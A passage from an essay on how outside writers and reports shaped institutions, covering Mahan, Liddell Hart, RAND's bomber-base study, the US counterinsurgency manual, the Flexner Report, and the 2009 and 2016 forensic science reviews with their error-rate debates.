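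Stephen Rosen disagreed in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He thought that politicians seldom know enough to redesign an armed service, and that a dissenter who relies on them loses the respect of his colleagues. He argued that change in peacetime comes from respected senior officers who open a route to promotion for younger officers practising the new way of fighting. Rear Admiral William Moffett, for example, worked to let American naval aviators command aircraft carriers and rise to admiral.

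A writer could influence doctrine in either account, by persuading a minister in Posen's or a general in Rosen's. The four cases below are famous because people credit the writing with influencing it, so they can't show how often armed forces ignore what scholars and civilians tell them.

### Mahan, an author inside the navy

Alfred Thayer Mahan was a captain in the US Navy when he published *The Influence of Sea Power upon History, 1660–1783* in 1890. The book grew out of his lectures at the Naval War College, whose founder, Stephen Luce, had recruited him to teach there. Mahan argued from the history of Britain's naval wars that countries grow rich through seaborne trade, and that a country needs a fleet that can defeat the enemy's in battle to protect its own trade and cut off the enemy's. The US Navy then planned mainly to defend harbours and send cruisers after merchant ships, but Mahan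 called reliance on such raids "a most dangerous delusion".

Mahan had commanded warships, so he was an outsider only to decisions about which ships to build. Some of his superiors still thought scholarship had no place in a naval career. In 1893 Francis Ramsay, who controlled officers' postings, sent Mahan back to sea against his wishes and reportedly said it was not a naval officer's business to write books.

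The dates make the influence of Mahan's book on American shipbuilding hard to establish. Benjamin Tracy, the civilian secretary of the navy, called for a fleet of 20 battleships in late 1889, several months before the book appeared, though he may have already picked up Mahan's ideas through the War College. Congress approved three battleships in June 1890, only weeks after publication. In 1894 the German emperor Wilhelm II wrote that he was "devouring" the book and that all his ships carried it. He already wanted a large navy, so Mahan probably just gave him better arguments for one.

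Posen's theory fits the American case better than Rosen's because a civilian secretary and Congress made the decision. Luce gave officers a place to study strategy, but the navy promoted them mostly by seniority until 1916, so an ambitious lieutenant gained little by mastering the subject.

Mahan was also partly wrong. In 1917 German submarines came much closer to defeating Britain by sinking merchant ships than the German battle fleet ever did.

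### Liddell Hart and the German generals

Basil Liddell Hart left the British army as a captain and became the country's leading military journalist. In the 1920s, he and Major General J. F. C. Fuller argued that tanks should operate in large, fast-moving forces. *Liddell Hart and the Mearsheimer Critique* (Luvaas, 1990) quotes a 1925 passage in which Liddell Hart argued that massed tanks should strike an enemy's communications and command centres. German armoured divisions did much the same in France in 1940. After the war, Liddell Hart became known as a prophet whose work the Germans had studied while the British ignored it.

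The political scientist John Mearsheimer attacked this story in *Liddell Hart and the Weight of History* (1988), working largely from Liddell Hart's own papers. He found that Liddell Hart had changed his mind in the 1930s. According to Howard's summary of the evidence in *Change of Hart* (1989), Liddell Hart thought by 1939 that anti-tank guns and mobile defenders had made a rapid armoured victory impossible. He therefore opposed sending a British army to fight beside the French. Neville Chamberlain's government used his advice to justify a policy of "limited liability", and reluctantly agreed to equip the army for a war on the Continent only in the spring of 1939. Liddell Hart did influence policy before the war, but in nearly the opposite direction to the one he later claimed.

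Mearsheimer also accused Liddell Hart of manufacturing testimonials. *A Very Special Relationship* (Searle, 1998) describes how Liddell Hart got into a prison camp for German generals near his home in 1945. He made at least 15 visits and interviewed 12 of the generals through an interpreter, since he spoke no German. They had reason to please him, as war crimes trials were approaching and they had few other friends in Britain. A British officer overheard several of them discussing what "historical line" to take with their visitor. He warned Liddell Hart, who refused to believe him.

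Liddell Hart later wrote to Heinz Guderian, one of the creators of the German tank force, suggesting what Guderian might say about Liddell Hart's influence. A paragraph crediting him with the idea of long-range armoured strikes then appeared in the English edition of Guderian's memoirs, though it was not in the original German edition.

Jay Luvaas and Michael Howard, who wrote the best-known defences, had both been protégés of Liddell Hart, and both conceded most of the facts about the testimonials. Liddell Hart had edited Luvaas's writing too, once making him insert "deep" before "strategic penetration" in a description of Liddell Hart's earlier work. Luvaas thought Liddell Hart sincerely believed he had meant "deep" all along. A former member of Erwin Rommel's staff told Luvaas that Rommel had often spoken well of Liddell Hart's writings, though Luvaas accepted that this did not make Rommel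 a pupil.

Howard disagreed with Mearsheimer mainly about why Liddell Hart changed his mind. Mearsheimer attributed the change to Liddell Hart's alienation from the British army, while Howard thought he had reasoned his way to it. Howard also thought that the German attack of 1940 would have failed against a French army that was ready for it. This is a fair defence of Liddell Hart's judgement, but it doesn't support his claim to have taught the Germans.

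Gat's *British Armour Theory and the Rise of the Panzer Arm* offers a stronger defence because it uses German records from before the war. Gat concluded that British theory and practice did inspire the creators of the German tank force. Most German writers on tanks in the 1930s cited Fuller. In 1935 one of them, Walther Nehring, presented Liddell Hart as Fuller's partner and pointed to British army exercises as the result of their work. German officers could have learned from those exercises without reading either man.

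Liddell Hart's claim to have invented the German method is still disputed. McAleer (2025), in *Book Review*, praises Bruce Newsome's new biography for its thorough evidence against the claim. On the evidence so far, Liddell Hart was one of several British influences and a smaller one than Fuller. A citation from before an author became famous, like Nehring's, is much stronger evidence of influence than a testimonial the author solicited, which shows very little.

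Liddell Hart's influence on American doctrine is easier to document. The US Army's 1986 operations manual said that an ideal attack should resemble his "expanding torrent", in which troops pour through gaps in the enemy's defences and widen them. His phrase had reached written policy, the third step on the scale of adoption, 16 years after his death.

The British case supports Posen's view of who had the power to change doctrine. In 1937 Liddell Hart became an unofficial adviser to the war secretary, Leslie Hore-Belisha, and ministers imposed their preferences on the army. But their intervention left the army less ready for the war it had to fight, so civilian control does not guarantee better doctrine.

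Officers' careers mattered too, as Rosen would expect. Percy Hobart had commanded Britain's first permanent tank brigade, but by 1940 the army had retired him and he was a corporal in the Home Guard, a force of part-time volunteers. Guderian had meanwhile become the general in charge of Germany's mobile troops. But politicians influenced both careers. Hitler supported Guderian, and Winston Churchill brought Hobart back into the army.

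### RAND and the bomber bases

RAND employed civilian researchers in California and got most of its money from the US Air Force. In 1951 the Air Staff, the service's headquarters, asked RAND to help choose overseas bases for nuclear bombers. The obvious choice was to put them near the Soviet Union. RAND's *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* quotes General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, making that case to the Senate. He said a bomber that had to refuel two or three times in the air could fly only two or three missions a month, instead of 15 or 20.

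Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained in mathematical logic, led the study. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared four ways of operating. The team considered each possible base's distance from the targets, the best places to enter Soviet airspace, sources of supply, and the points from which the Soviets could attack the base. They then estimated how these distances together affected the cost of a campaign, including the bombers that the Air Force would lose on the ground.

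| Where the bombers operate from | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Short flights | Soviet bombers could destroy most of them on the ground |
| Overseas bases further back | Somewhat safer | Longer flights, and still within Soviet reach |
| US bases, with refuelling in the air | Least exposed to attack | Tanker aircraft are very expensive |
| US bases, with brief refuelling stops overseas | Few bombers on exposed bases at any time | The stops themselves need protection |

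The team recommended the last option. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the same money would pay for 150 bombers near the Soviet Union or 100 in the United States. If a surprise attack destroyed 80% of the nearby force but only 20% of the distant one, 30 nearby bombers would survive, compared with 80 distant ones. Someone who counted only missions per dollar would wrongly choose the nearby bases.

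In an essay for a RAND anniversary volume, the analyst Carl Builder writes that Air Force planners had assumed they would get enough warning to launch their bombers first. Wohlstetter's team instead asked what the Air Force could still do after the Soviets had struck first. This question became central to the theory of nuclear deterrence, because an enemy who can destroy the bombers on the ground has little reason to fear them.

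The team completed its analysis in 1953, after Vandenberg had asked for faster progress, and published the full report in April 1954. In the meantime it briefed the Air Staff and the commands, 92 times by the usual count. An Air Staff committee did its own analysis of the study and reported in September 1953. Officers could easily leave a long report unread, but at a briefing they could raise objections, and the team could prepare better answers for the next audience.

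The Air Force's senior council accepted the central finding that autumn. It agreed that planners must account for the vulnerability of bases, that the service should protect important facilities against atomic attack, and that overseas bases should serve mainly for refuelling. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear weapon in August, which probably made the generals more receptive.

Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, was harder to persuade. Its commander, Curtis LeMay, preferred aerial refuelling and wanted more aircraft. The command kept rotating bombers overseas for several years. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) warned that a well-planned surprise attack could still prevent a sizable American retaliation. It criticised official war games in which the Soviet attackers flew straight into American defences instead of around them.

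The 1956 report contained about fifty recommendations, which together would cost roughly 5% of planned spending on Strategic Air Command and its defence. The Air Force partly adopted some of them. By 1960 it kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, in line with RAND's call for a faster response to warning. But it never built the blast-resistant bomber shelters RAND wanted, and relied on warning and speed instead.

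RAND had generally assumed weaker Soviet forces than American intelligence estimated, to avoid being accused of alarmism. But intelligence agencies were overestimating Soviet bomber production in the mid-1950s, so even RAND's lower figures may have been too high. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) acknowledged that the defences originally recommended for the 1950s would be useless against ballistic missiles.

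RAND has told much of this history itself, and it benefits from the account that its analysts saw the danger first. LeMay had his own reasons for flying from the United States, so the Air Force might have brought many bombers home without Wohlstetter. RAND has a stronger claim to have influenced the Air Force's reasoning, because the council adopted vulnerability as a test for its plans.

Civilians did the persuading, but this case does not support Posen, whose theory is about political leaders who can give orders. Wohlstetter had no such authority. The generals made the decision, as Rosen's theory expects, but nobody created the new career path it also expects. Persuasion may have been enough because pilots could fly from Kansas instead of England without joining a new branch of the profession.

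### The counterinsurgency manual

In 2003 few American officers knew much about counterinsurgency, the fight against rebels who live among the population. The army issued an interim manual in October 2004, after the war in Iraq had turned into that kind of fight. According to a U.S. Army history, it was mostly about tactics, and the army had to replace it within two years. The deadline gave Lieutenant General David Petraeus, who had just returned from his second tour in Iraq, a chance to produce a more ambitious manual.

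Petraeus and the Marine Corps general James Mattis sponsored a joint manual. Conrad Crane, a historian and retired lieutenant colonel, led the writing team. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC and the Release of FM 3-24, Counterinsurgency* describes the team's members as experts from the military, academia and the private sector, though most were in uniform. John Nagl, one of the writers, recounts in *Small Wars Journal* that Crane brought the core team together in December 2005.

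In February 2006 the team discussed its draft at a large conference. Journalists attended (MountainRunner, 2007), as did people from human rights groups and other government agencies. In the FORCE interview *Counterterrorism Is Cheaper than Counterinsurgency*, Crane recalled that Petraeus usually dealt with opponents by including them in the process. If someone criticised the manual in print, Petraeus had a colleague write an immediate reply. The army's intelligence centre still disliked the material on social and cultural intelligence, among other proposals, and delayed the manual, which came out in December 2006.

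Many of the manual's ideas came from *Counterinsurgency Warfare* (1964) by David Galula, a French officer who had commanded a company in Algeria. Galula argued that both sides compete for the population's support. He recommended that troops first drive the rebels out of an area, then stay to protect the inhabitants while local leaders build a government that people will defend. The manual included an annotated bibliography, which was new for an army manual. ltmurnau (2008) reproduces its list of classics, with Galula near the top.

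Galula, like Mahan, had done the work he wrote about, and he was an outsider only to the American army. His record is less impressive than his reputation. France lost Algeria, and the historian Grégor Mathias found in *Galula in Algeria* (2011) that Galula's success in his own district was limited and did not last.

The manual was also demanding. It gave a common minimum of 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, so a city of 6 million, roughly the size of Baghdad, would need 120,000. World Politics Review's *Counterinsurgency* lists five tasks that soldiers had to take on in roughly equal measure, though few had trained for most of them: protecting the population, improving government, fighting corruption, running economic projects and establishing the rule of law.

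Some units adopted the doctrine before it was official. *Learning and Adapting to Win* reports that Major General J. D. Thurman, who commanded a division in Baghdad, gave the draft to all his brigade and battalion commanders in the autumn of 2006. Others had worked out similar methods without it. In 2005 Colonel H. R. McMaster's regiment cleared the Iraqi city of Tal Afar and then set up small posts among its inhabitants. The manual drew on experience of this kind, so a unit that used its methods was not necessarily following the text.

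In 2007 Petraeus took command in Iraq and moved many troops from large bases into Baghdad's neighbourhoods. Civilian deaths fell by more than half between 2007 and 2008, but nobody can isolate the manual's share of that fall, because about 30,000 more American troops had also arrived and many Sunni fighters had changed sides. *Testing the Surge* (2012), by Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro, concluded that violence fell because of both the reinforcements, with their new methods, and the Sunni fighters' change of sides, and that neither would have been enough alone.

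Compliance was less consistent in Afghanistan. Colonel Harry Tunnell, who led a brigade in Kandahar in 2009, openly preferred an older approach focused on destroying enemy fighters. The manual remained the army's main guide to counterinsurgency for eight years. Its 2014 replacement gave commanders a wider choice of methods, after the Afghan war had shown how hard it was to build a government that people would defend.

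The manual's origin fits Rosen's account, because a respected general sponsored it while the Pentagon's civilian leaders showed little interest in counterinsurgency. Its use across Iraq fits Posen's, because President George W. Bush replaced the commander there with Petraeus and sent the reinforcements despite the doubts of his most senior military advisers. Without those decisions, the manual might have gone unused in much of the country.

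Rosen's point about careers applied to McMaster, whose methods in Tal Afar had become a model for the new doctrine. Promotion boards passed him over for brigadier general in 2006 and 2007. In late 2007 the army brought Petraeus back from Iraq to lead the next board, which selected McMaster.

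## Outside reports on medical schools and forensic science

Abraham Flexner's *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (1910) is the best-known example of an outsider's report credited with remaking a profession. American states could reform medical schools by refusing to license their graduates, a harsher tool than an army's power to promote officers who practise a new doctrine. Two later reports on forensic science had more eminent authors, but prosecutors, examiners and many courts resisted them for years.

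### A schoolteacher inspects the medical schools

Flexner was a former schoolteacher from Kentucky who had never studied medicine. *Lessons learned*, a history of veterinary specialty training, recounts that Henry Pritchett, president of the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, knew Flexner's 1908 book on the failings of American colleges. The foundation's trustees approved the survey of medical schools in November 1908.

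For each of the 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada, Flexner recorded the entrance requirements, the number of students and teachers, the school's income, its laboratories and its access to hospital patients. He checked his findings against inspections by the American Medical Association (AMA). Some schools complained that one brief visit could not do them justice, and Pritchett answered that a trained observer could quickly see what mattered most. Flexner later recalled that when an osteopathic school in Iowa kept its laboratories locked during his tour, he went back alone, paid the janitor to open them and found only desks, chairs and small blackboards.

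Flexner's model was the Johns Hopkins medical school, which had opened in Baltimore in 1893. It required a bachelor's degree for admission and had an endowment, full-time laboratory teachers and its own hospital. He did not expect every school to match it. He wanted students to have two years of college before medical school, or a complete high school education in the South, where there were fewer colleges.

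Many schools fell far short of this. One in California had nine students, a small box of bones and the dried remains of a single cadaver, and Flexner called it "a disgrace to the state whose laws permit its existence". He wrote that neither of the two schools in Arkansas "has a single redeeming feature".

Flexner also estimated that a good school with 250 students would cost $100,000 to $150,000 a year, not counting its hospital, and would collect about $40,000 in fees. Nearly half of the existing schools had incomes below $10,000. He therefore proposed keeping 31 schools in the United States and four in Canada. The other 120 would close or merge, which was less drastic than it sounds because 66 of them had fewer than 100 students each.

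### Who closed the schools

The AMA counted about 160 medical schools in the United States in 1904, 131 in 1910, 95 in 1915 and 85 in 1920, excluding Canadian and osteopathic schools. The number was already falling by about five a year before the Flexner Report came out in 1910, and fell by about seven a year over the next five years. More than half of the schools had closed or merged by 1935, according to PAHx's *Flexner Report*, a page from a society for the history of physician assistants.

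The historian Robert Hudson argued in *Abraham Flexner in Perspective* (1972) that Flexner had hastened a reform that others had begun. Flexner's own text supports this. He reported that a dozen schools had closed within a year, and that running a medical school for profit had "ceased to pay" because laboratories were expensive.

The AMA had already set up a Council on Medical Education in 1904, which graded schools A, B or C (*The necessary future of chiropractic education*). *The Revisions of the First Autobiography of AT Still*, a study of the founder of osteopathy, reports that the council approved only 82 of 160 schools. In 1908 the council asked the Carnegie Foundation for a survey, to promote its own reforms and get rid of weak schools faster (*Medical specialty certification in the United States*). Doctors who publicly condemned their competitors' schools would have looked self-interested.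 Pritchett agreed to give the council no special prominence in the report, although its secretary, Nathan Colwell, inspected schools with Flexner. Flexner was an outsider to medicine, but insiders had asked for his report and supplied much of the evidence.

State licensing boards gave the criticism force. Flexner wrote that "the power to examine is the power to destroy", but most boards used that power badly, relying on written tests that students could pass by memorising model answers. In 1906 the worst school in Chicago, which had no laboratory teaching and no hospital, got the best results in the city. Flexner wanted boards to make candidates examine patients, and to turn away graduates of hopeless schools. In 1912 several boards formed a federation that accepted the AMA's grades, and many states stopped licensing graduates of the lowest-rated schools, which removed the main reason to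 attend them.

Flexner joined the General Education Board, a Rockefeller charity, which eventually gave more than $80 million to medical education and favoured a small group of the surviving schools. One of its first large grants, in 1913, paid for full-time clinical professors at Johns Hopkins. Some leading doctors thought full-time professors were a mistake. William Osler, who had helped found the school, warned in a 1911 letter against handing future doctors to teachers out of touch with ordinary practice. *Rockefeller, the Flexner Report, and the American Medical Association*, an article about the medical establishment's conflict with homeopathy, quotes the letter, along with a later historian's view that "large sums of money" silenced such critics.

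The revisionists are right about the direction of change, but they can underrate the effect of publicity. Between 1870 and 1930, schools closed in response to published criticism, first from the Illinois State Board of Health and later from the AMA and Flexner. The two Arkansas schools merged under the state university in 1911, much as Flexner had suggested. He gave reformers a readable case for a policy they already wanted, and probably brought it about some years sooner.

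### Fewer doctors, and fewer Black doctors

The closures seem to have saved lives. Clay, Miller and colleagues, in *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, compared American counties by their distance from closing schools, when those schools closed and how many doctors the schools had trained. Closures within 300 miles reduced the number of doctors per person by 4%. Infant mortality fell by 8% and other mortality by 4%, which suggests that badly trained doctors had been doing harm. The estimates measure the effect of the closures, whatever caused them, so only part of the credit belongs to Flexner.

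*Medical education reforms and the origins of the rural physician shortage* (Moehling, Niemesh and colleagues, 2020) found that new graduates became less likely to settle in rural areas as medical schools raised their standards. Flexner had expected a surplus of doctors to last for a generation.

The damage to Black medical education was more serious. Seven Black medical schools were open in 1910, and Flexner recommended keeping two, Howard in Washington and Meharry in Nashville. *HBCUs and the Production of Doctors* quotes his description of the other five as "in no position to make any contribution of value". All five had closed by 1923. Most white schools refused Black students or took very few, so the closures left Black applicants with few alternatives. Flexner also assumed that Black doctors would treat only Black patients, and he justified their training partly as protecting white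 people from infection.

*Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates of Closed Historically Black Medical Schools* (Campbell, Corral and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the five closed schools could have trained between 27,773 and 35,315 more doctors by 2019. This assumes that every school survived and grew to 100 graduates a year. Knoxville Medical College, which had averaged fewer than three a year, would have needed to grow more than thirtyfold. Assuming that only the two strongest schools survived, the estimate falls to between 10,587 and 13,403.

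Even the lower figures are speculative, because the schools were poor and enrolment had been falling since 1906. That year, a rule requiring a high school diploma began to exclude Black students who came from segregated school systems. The loss may still have been avoidable. Flexner wrote that Howard and Meharry needed much more money, and donors could have improved several of the other schools instead of letting them close. He applied nearly the same standard to schools whose students had very different chances of going elsewhere.

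### The demand for error rates

Forensic examiners often have to decide whether two samples came from the same source, such as a fingerprint found on a window and one taken from a suspect. For most of the twentieth century, many of them told juries that their methods were infallible. In 2004, FBI examiners matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and the FBI jailed him for two weeks. Spanish police then traced the print to someone else.

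Congress commissioned a review of forensic science as a whole, which cost $1.5 million according to the blog Karas on Crime. The committee included forensic scientists, medical examiners, judges and academics, and spent about 18 months on meetings and testimony, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Forensic Science*. The National Academy of Sciences published the findings in February 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. The committee concluded that, apart from DNA analysis, no method had been rigorously shown to consistently link evidence to one particular person or object. It called for research into error rates, compulsory accreditation of laboratories and certification of examiners, laboratories independent of the police, and a new federal institute to oversee the field.

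Seven years later, President Obama's science advisers, known as PCAST, returned to the question of validity. The White House (2016) cited wrongful convictions and new research among the reasons. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) proposed a simple test for methods that depend on an examiner's judgement. Researchers ask many examiners whether pairs of samples have the same source, already knowing the answers, and count the errors. This is called a black-box study because it measures how often examiners are right without studying how they decide.

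| Method | PCAST's conclusion | False-positive rate in suitable studies | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Valid, but with more errors than jurors would expect | 1 in 604 in one study, 1 in 24 in another | 1 in 306 and 1 in 18 |
| Firearms | Not yet shown to be valid | 1 in 66, from a single study | 1 in 46 |
| Matching a shoe print to one particular shoe | No meaningful evidence of validity | No suitable study | Unknown |
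| Bite marks | Not valid, and unlikely to become so | No suitable study | Unknown |

A false positive is a match between items from different sources, and how often it happens matters to a jury. Suppose a gunman leaves a cartridge case in a city with 1,000 pistols of the right model, and the examiner always recognises the pistol that fired it. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 66, the examiner would also wrongly match about 15 of the other 999. If police picked a suspect's pistol at random from the 1,000 and it matched, the chance that it had fired the case would be about 1 in 16, or 6%. At a rate of 1 in a million, the chance would be 99.9%.

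Police usually have other evidence. If a witness's testimony had already made it 50% likely that the suspect's pistol was the right one, a match would raise the chance to about 98.5%. A match can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on the rest of the case and on the error rate. Jurors can't judge its strength if they hear only that the cartridge case "matched", and they will give it too much weight if they hear that the method never fails.

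### Prosecutors, examiners and the Justice Department reply

The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 chief prosecutors, objected to the logic of PCAST's report in a November 2016 letter to Obama. It had already accused PCAST of ignoring research and taking over the courts' job of deciding what evidence to admit. The FBI (2016) agreed that forensic science was critical to criminal justice, but complained that PCAST had invented its own criteria for validity and overlooked studies that seemed to meet them. Attorney General Loretta Lynch announced that the Justice Department would not adopt the recommendations on admissibility. In the terms of Cabana's review of doctors, nearly all of this would count as lack of agreement, since the objectors all knew about the report.

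PCAST asked its critics for the studies they said it had overlooked. In an addendum the following January, PCAST (2017) concluded that none of the material it received changed its main findings. This was a fair way to settle the factual part of the dispute, and it makes the FBI's complaint about overlooked studies look weak.

The complaint about the criteria has more merit. In 2021 the Justice Department argued that black-box studies were not the only way to validate a method, and that an average error rate from volunteers does not give the rate for a particular examiner in a particular case. This is true, but the real rate could be higher than the average, because people who know they are being tested may be unusually careful. An average is still more informative than the claim of no errors it replaced.

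Forensic statisticians, including Ian Evett and John Buckleton, raised a different objection. They agreed that the field needed reform but thought PCAST had relied too heavily on error rates. A clear, complete fingerprint and a smudged fragment might both count as a "match", although the first is much stronger evidence. The statisticians preferred that examiners state how much more probable the observed similarities are if the two prints came from the same finger than if they did not. This is a better way to express the evidence where the data exist, but researchers would still have to test whether the examiners' figures were accurate.

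Examiners were divided over the 2009 report. Within days of its release, their main professional body, the International Association for Identification, told members not to claim a zero error rate. Its president also wrote to senators for the hearing published as *The Need to Strengthen Forensic Science in the United States* (U.S. Senate, 2009). Firearms examiners were more defensive and argued that decades of training exercises and published studies had already validated their work.

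### What the courts did

Since 1993, federal judges have had to check that expert evidence is reliable, and the Supreme Court listed the error rate as one factor to consider. PCAST was asking judges to apply a rule they already had. Most judges continued to admit the evidence. Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law (2016), a blog that indexes reactions to PCAST's report, quotes a legal treatise by David Faigman and others saying that courts had "largely ignored" a near-consensus among academic scientists. The Supreme Court cited the 2009 report within months, but in a case about whether laboratory analysts must testify in person.

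The clearest change has been in firearms cases, where some judges now admit the evidence but limit what the examiner may claim. In 2019 a judge in Washington, D.C. let an examiner testify only that a gun could not be ruled out as the source. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 in *Abruquah v. State* that an examiner could tell the jury whether the marks on bullets were consistent with the defendant's gun, but should not have said that the bullets came from it.

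The Maryland judges had to consider how to count "inconclusive" answers, which can greatly change an error rate. In the study behind PCAST's figure of 1 in 66, examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They wrongly declared 22 matches and called 735 comparisons inconclusive. PCAST left out the inconclusives, which gives 22 errors in 1,443. Counting them as acceptable answers lowers the rate to 1 in 99, while counting them as errors raises it to 35%. Neither extreme seems right. An examiner who says "I can't tell" does not incriminate anyone, but one who says it much more often in a study than in real cases will look more accurate than they are.

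### Standards, testimony and rules since 2009

Congress did not create the federal institute, and bills in 2011 and 2014 to require accreditation and certification failed. The Justice Department and NIST instead set up the National Commission on Forensic Science in 2013. Attorney General Jeff Sessions let it expire in April 2017.

NIST also organised committees, made up largely of practitioners, to approve technical standards. By 2025 their registry held more than 200. Laboratories decide whether to follow the standards and report their own progress, as Ontario's hospitals reported their own use of the surgical checklist. The number of laboratories that have declared adoption is therefore weak evidence of what examiners do. In 2023 NIST published a review of bite-mark analysis and found that the data did not support the technique's basic assumptions.

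The Justice Department changed how its experts testify while continuing to reject PCAST's conclusions. In 2016 it told them to stop using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" unless a judge required it. Starting in 2018, it issued rules for each discipline that forbid its examiners to claim certainty or a zero error rate, or to say that no other source could have left a mark. Examiners may still tell a jury they have identified the source. The rules bind only the department's staff, but state and local laboratories do most of the country's forensic work.

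Since December 2023, an amendment to Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has required the side that calls an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, including reliable application of the method. Many judges had been leaving these questions to the jury. The official note adds that forensic experts should avoid claims of absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and that judges should get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. State courts, which hear most criminal cases, have their own rules.

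A larger firearms study published in 2023 found false-positive rates of about 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases, though critics raise the same problem about inconclusive answers. Examiners and the FBI had disputed PCAST's standard, but they helped produce the kind of study it required.

### Why medicine changed faster

The power to exclude probably explains most of the difference. A licensing board that rejected a medical school shut out all its graduates at once, whereas a judge who limits a firearms examiner's testimony does so in only one trial, and another judge may admit the same testimony in full. Defendants often cannot afford an expert to challenge it. Most plead guilty, so no judge examines the method in their cases.

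In medicine, insiders' support mattered but was not enough. Flexner notes that reformers founded the AMA in the 1840s to raise entrance standards and make degree requirements uniform, and that neither had happened by 1910. Yale had tried to raise its requirements even earlier but retreated when other schools did not follow. Doctors had wanted better schools for some sixty years but made fast progress only once states could turn graduates away.

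They also stood to gain from the reform, since fewer schools meant fewer competitors. Forensic practitioners had more mixed incentives. Their organisations had lobbied for the 2009 study, partly in the hope of more funding, and many of them supported certification and research. But an examiner who concedes an error rate invites questions about old convictions, whereas a medical school could improve its teaching without having to reopen the cases of its former graduates' patients. In 2015 the FBI acknowledged that its hair examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in at least 90% of the trial transcripts it had reviewed.

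The Rockefeller grants made reform attractive to the medical schools that survived. Forensic laboratories have received some federal research money, but no comparable reward for adopting the new standards. Many also have case backlogs, and validation studies take examiners away from casework.

Demand from users explains less of the reform than one might expect. Pritchett complained that patients made "only the slightest inquiry" into a doctor's training, so they did not drive the reform of medical schools. The main users of forensic work, police and prosecutors, want answers that will hold up in court, and until recently a confident match usually did. The defence lawyers' association (NACDL) welcomed PCAST's report in *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) Issues Major Forensic Science Report* (2016), but defence lawyers do not run the laboratories.

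Two jurisdictions have tightened control over forensic work. Ward, Edmond and colleagues presented PCAST's report to readers abroad as "Advice from America" in *Forensic science, reliability and scientific validity*. England and Wales have since given their forensic regulator legal powers to act against laboratories that endanger justice, and a binding code took effect in October 2023. After scandals at its police laboratory, Houston moved the work to an independent centre in 2014. The centre's managers slip test samples into the ordinary caseload, so examiners do not know which cases are tests. Houston therefore has a record of errors made under conditions close to those of normal work, which most black-box studies cannot provide because they rely on volunteers.
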